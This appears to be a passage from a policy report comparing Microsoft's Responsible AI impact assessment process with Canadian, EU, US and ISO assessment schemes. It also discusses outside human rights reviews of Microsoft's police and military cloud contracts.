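The Azure Face service stopped estimating people's age, gender and emotions, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article about the revised Standard. Existing customers could keep using these features until June 2023. New customers had to apply for access to face recognition and text-to-speech services.

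As of Microsoft's 2025 report, these restrictions still applied to facial recognition and custom neural voice, which generates synthetic speech. Only approved customers can use these services, and Microsoft may require them to register each use or get it approved in advance. Government agencies must meet strict criteria to use facial recognition. Customers may not use a synthetic voice to impersonate a political figure in a way that could mislead the public.

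The 2022 changes show that Microsoft was willing to withdraw features customers were using. They are weaker evidence about review before release, because Microsoft had already released those features.

Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 before launching it in autumn 2025 and found that it could depict children without being explicitly asked to, for instance in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive before launch, even though it would then block some harmless images. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, is a Sensitive Use. Microsoft limited its first release, in May 2026, to selected US adults to match the participants in its user research.

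Microsoft's rule for frontier models is firmer than the rules in version 2. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. If the company finds a risk under the framework that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment, according to its 2025 disclosure. Microsoft does not say there whether it has ever done so.

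Some problems are found only after release. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the audit log, which customers use to see who has opened what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records in a separate logging system, reported finding no confirmed attacks or evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. In 2025 the company's security centre received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft does not say how many of those cases concerned products that had passed a Sensitive Use review.

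## How it compares with other impact assessments

Microsoft requires an assessment of every AI system it builds, while governments generally require one only for systems that could seriously affect people's rights, safety or access to services. But governments impose duties that Microsoft's rules lack, such as publishing the results or switching off a system that does not comply.

Three of the five schemes compared here are government rules. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire for federal departments that automate decisions about people. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. The fourth scheme is a pair of international standards. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance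 on assessing an AI system's impact, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for certification. In the fifth, a company commissions outsiders to assess its effect on human rights.

| Scheme | Who must do it | When | How risk is graded | Who checks | What becomes public | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, version 2 | Teams building any AI system | Before development, every year and before each release stage | No score; three Sensitive Use triggers | Reviewers within the company; the Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses | The blank form and overall case numbers | Redesign, extra requirements or refusal, but no automatic block |
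| Canada | Federal departments automating decisions about clients | At the start of design, before launch, then on a schedule | A score sets one of four levels | Outside experts from Level II up | The final results and a summary of the experts' review | Stricter safeguards and more senior approval |
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use, with updates when circumstances change | The law lists high-risk uses | The national regulator receives the results | A summary, for most public authorities | The user applies its planned safeguards; regulators can enforce the Act |
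| US, M-25-21 | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Before use, then periodically | High-impact or not | A reviewer in the agency who did not develop the system | An inventory of AI uses | The agency stops using the AI if it cannot comply, unless it grants a waiver |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Organisations that want certification under 42001; 42005 is optional guidance | At planned intervals and before significant changes | The organisation sets its own criteria | Internal auditors and an outside certification body | Usually just the certificate | The organisation corrects faults or risks losing its certificate |
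| Outside human rights assessment | Companies that choose to commission one | At any time, often after a product is in use | By the severity of harm and the company's connection to it | The outside assessors | Whatever the company agrees to publish | Recommendations, which the company can decline |

### How Canada's score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw score of up to 169 points. Questions about data and about the impact on people account for almost two thirds of that maximum.

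A department can earn up to 77 points for mitigation, for example by consulting the people affected or giving them a way to challenge decisions. If it earns at least 80% of these points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score; otherwise the raw score stays the same. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level.

For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay in Level III.

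One point can therefore matter a great deal under the requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since revised the directive, so some details may have changed.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Who makes the final decision | Special approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system can | None |
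| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system can | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II, departments must also tell people that they are automating a decision. Staff training becomes more demanding at each level. A system with a high score is still allowed, but the project team no longer decides whether to launch it.

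A score makes projects easier to compare, but a team that has not investigated a risk can end up with a lower score, because Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. The team can correct this in the second assessment, before launch.

A score can also hide one serious concern among many reassuring answers. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine learning system for processing benefits claims scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. The rating may be reasonable, since staff check a random sample of the claims where the system predicts no change in benefits. But Microsoft would probably have sent the same system to central review because it affects access to social welfare.

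### Rules for the organisations that use AI

Microsoft's form is mainly for developers, whereas Article 27 and M-25-21 apply to the organisations that use a system. If a public hospital in France bought HEROS, and the law classed its use as high-risk, the hospital would have to do the Article 27 assessment.

Under Article 27, the hospital would describe how and how often it planned to use the system, who might be affected, the specific risks to them and how staff would oversee the system. It would also explain what it would do if something went wrong, including how people could complain. It could reuse the developer's assessment if the circumstances were similar, so a good form from the HEROS team could save it work.

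Article 27 exempts high-risk AI used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. It applies to private companies only if they provide public services or use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

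M-25-21 covers a narrower group but is stricter about the consequences. AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using high-impact AI, the agency must test it and assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects. A named official then signs to accept the risk. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. If they cannot comply, they must stop using the AI, though the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

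That makes the default the opposite of Microsoft's, where a team can usually still release a system that misses a target.

### International standards and Microsoft's advice to NIST

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. They can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI as a whole. To be certified, an organisation must have a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and keep records of the results. It can use 42005 to design that process.

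Microsoft holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification for products that include Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, so for these products an outside auditor checks that the company has an assessment process. Certification covers how the company manages its AI. It does not mean that the auditor agreed with the company's conclusions about any particular product, and the certificate does not disclose those conclusions.

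Microsoft has also encouraged other organisations to assess their systems. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In its April comments on the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), Microsoft urged NIST to promote impact assessments, arguing that they help organisations find and reduce risks in a structured way. NIST mentioned them in its next draft. In September, Microsoft (2022) asked NIST to add a specific recommendation to complete one for "relevant AI systems", and offered its own template as a model. In the final framework, published in January 2023, NIST asks teams to document potential impacts but does not prescribe a particular form.

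In the same letter, Microsoft asked NIST for more help measuring levels of risk and suggested risk matrices, which typically combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Microsoft's own impact assessment form has no scale for likelihood or severity.

### What outsiders found about Microsoft and the police

In June 2021 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft for an independent human rights assessment of its government contracts. Employees were also pressuring the company, according to *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (Bass, 2021). Microsoft agreed to an assessment that October, and the shareholders withdrew the proposal.

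Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) covers products licensed to US police and immigration authorities. Over about a year, the law firm read internal documents, visited Microsoft's headquarters for three days and interviewed more than 50 people, including 11 senior executives and representatives of 35 outside organisations. Microsoft paid for the work, but the firm controlled the research and conclusions.

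The assessors used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm. A company that causes harm, or contributes to it, should stop doing so and help remedy it. A company that is only "directly linked" to harm through its products or business relationships should try to prevent or reduce it, but does not have to remedy it.

Foley Hoag found no case in which Microsoft had caused harm. It concluded that Azure, Microsoft's general cloud platform, gave the company at most a direct link to abuses by police customers, and that there were good arguments for and against even that link. It compared the platform to building materials, which a customer could use for a warehouse or a detention camp.

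It reached a firmer conclusion about the Domain Awareness System, which Microsoft developed with the New York Police Department. The system combines camera feeds, licence plate reader data, arrest records and emergency calls. Because Microsoft had helped design it for the police, the assessors considered the company directly linked to any discriminatory policing or surveillance the system enabled. They did not think Microsoft had contributed to such harm, but called the question "a close one".

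Several of the firm's 23 recommendations concern Microsoft's own assessment process. The firm suggested adding police case studies to the Impact Assessment guide and asking affected communities directly for their views. It also advised Microsoft to re-examine its reviews of the riskiest uses and check that teams had followed the Standard.

The assessment had two large gaps. The assessors did not examine individual contracts, which Microsoft considered confidential, and they left out military customers after the company argued that including them would make the work too broad. The shareholders had specifically asked about military contracts, and many of the civil society representatives involved were disappointed.

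Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* criticises the analysis itself. Open MIC, which helped draft the shareholder proposal and was interviewed for the assessment, objects that the assessors ignored guidance from the UN's B-Tech Project on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. Under that guidance, a company may contribute to harm if it makes the harm possible, encourages it, or knows or should know about the risk and does nothing. Open MIC also rejects the comparison with building materials, arguing that digital products create distinctive risks, such as large-scale surveillance.

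This criticism is strongest for the New York system. Microsoft tailored it to the police, and the assessors wrote that the company knew about systematic abuses in policing. The guidance might not have changed their answer, because they also credited Microsoft with extensive efforts to reduce harm. But they should have worked through the guidance's criteria, especially since they complained that the Guiding Principles did not define the three categories clearly.

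Microsoft does not appear to have replied to Open MIC publicly. In the assessment, the company held that Azure is an "inert" platform and that customers control what they build on it.

Military use became a public controversy in August 2025, when The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. An earlier review for Microsoft had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms of service. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, a second investigation, by the law firm Covington & Burling, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and Microsoft disabled some of the military's cloud storage and AI services. The investigators looked only at Microsoft's business records because the company would not open a customer's data. Microsoft has since begun to strengthen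 the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and has given employees a new way to report concerns.

In *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a briefing supporting a 2025 shareholder proposal, investors pointed out that Microsoft had never publicly confirmed carrying out the review of military contracts that Foley Hoag recommended. They also argued that the company's outside reviews were too narrow and came only after bad publicity. An Impact Assessment might not have helped either, because cloud storage is not in itself an AI system and a team designing it would know little about what one customer would later store.

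### Would anyone have had to assess GovGPT?

GovGPT would probably have escaped all three government regimes.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites but includes one that officials use to recommend a course of action. GovGPT wrote its own answers rather than only providing links, but it did not help officials make decisions about anyone. In the EU, a public body running such a chatbot would have to make sure people knew they were talking to AI, but Article 27 would not apply because general information services are not on the list of high-risk uses. The American definition of high-impact AI would probably exclude GovGPT for a similar reason to Canada's.

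Callaghan Innovation would have needed an assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 only if it had sought certification that covered the chatbot. No rule would have required it to commission a human rights assessment. Of the six schemes, only Microsoft's Standard would clearly have required an assessment, and only if a Microsoft team had built the chatbot.

The government rules cover official decisions, so they don't apply when a person gets a wrong answer and then never applies for a benefit.

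### The case for internal and external assessment

The best argument for internal assessment is that a product team can change its plans before anyone writes code. New York's police and Microsoft announced their surveillance system in 2012, and Foley Hoag published its findings in 2023. By then the firm could recommend ways to limit the damage, but it was too late to suggest a different design. Product teams also know about data and features that outsiders may never see, and internal rules can cover thousands of ordinary products that no regulator would have time to examine.

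Canada makes early assessment mandatory. Departments must complete the government's questionnaire at the start of design and consult their lawyers even earlier.

Supporters of externally imposed duties want independence, publication and enforcement, of which independence is the hardest to achieve. Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires and, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, choose their own reviewers. The EU also relies on organisations to assess themselves, and in the United States the reviewer can work for the agency under review. Even an outside law firm depends on its client for access, as the missing military contracts show.

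Microsoft's assessment differs more clearly in publication and enforcement. Anyone can read and challenge a Canadian department's answers, whereas a weak answer on a Microsoft form may be seen only by the people who signed the form. Skipping an assessment breaks a government rule at an American agency but a company policy at Microsoft, which decides how to respond.

Publishing impact assessments may make teams less candid, because critics could read every worry they write down. Callaghan Innovation gave this reason for withholding GovGPT's stakeholder table. Canada reduces the problem by publishing the results of a structured questionnaire that the government designed to avoid revealing sensitive information. Microsoft could similarly publish a short list of the main harms and safeguards for each Sensitive Use it releases, and keep the team's working notes private.
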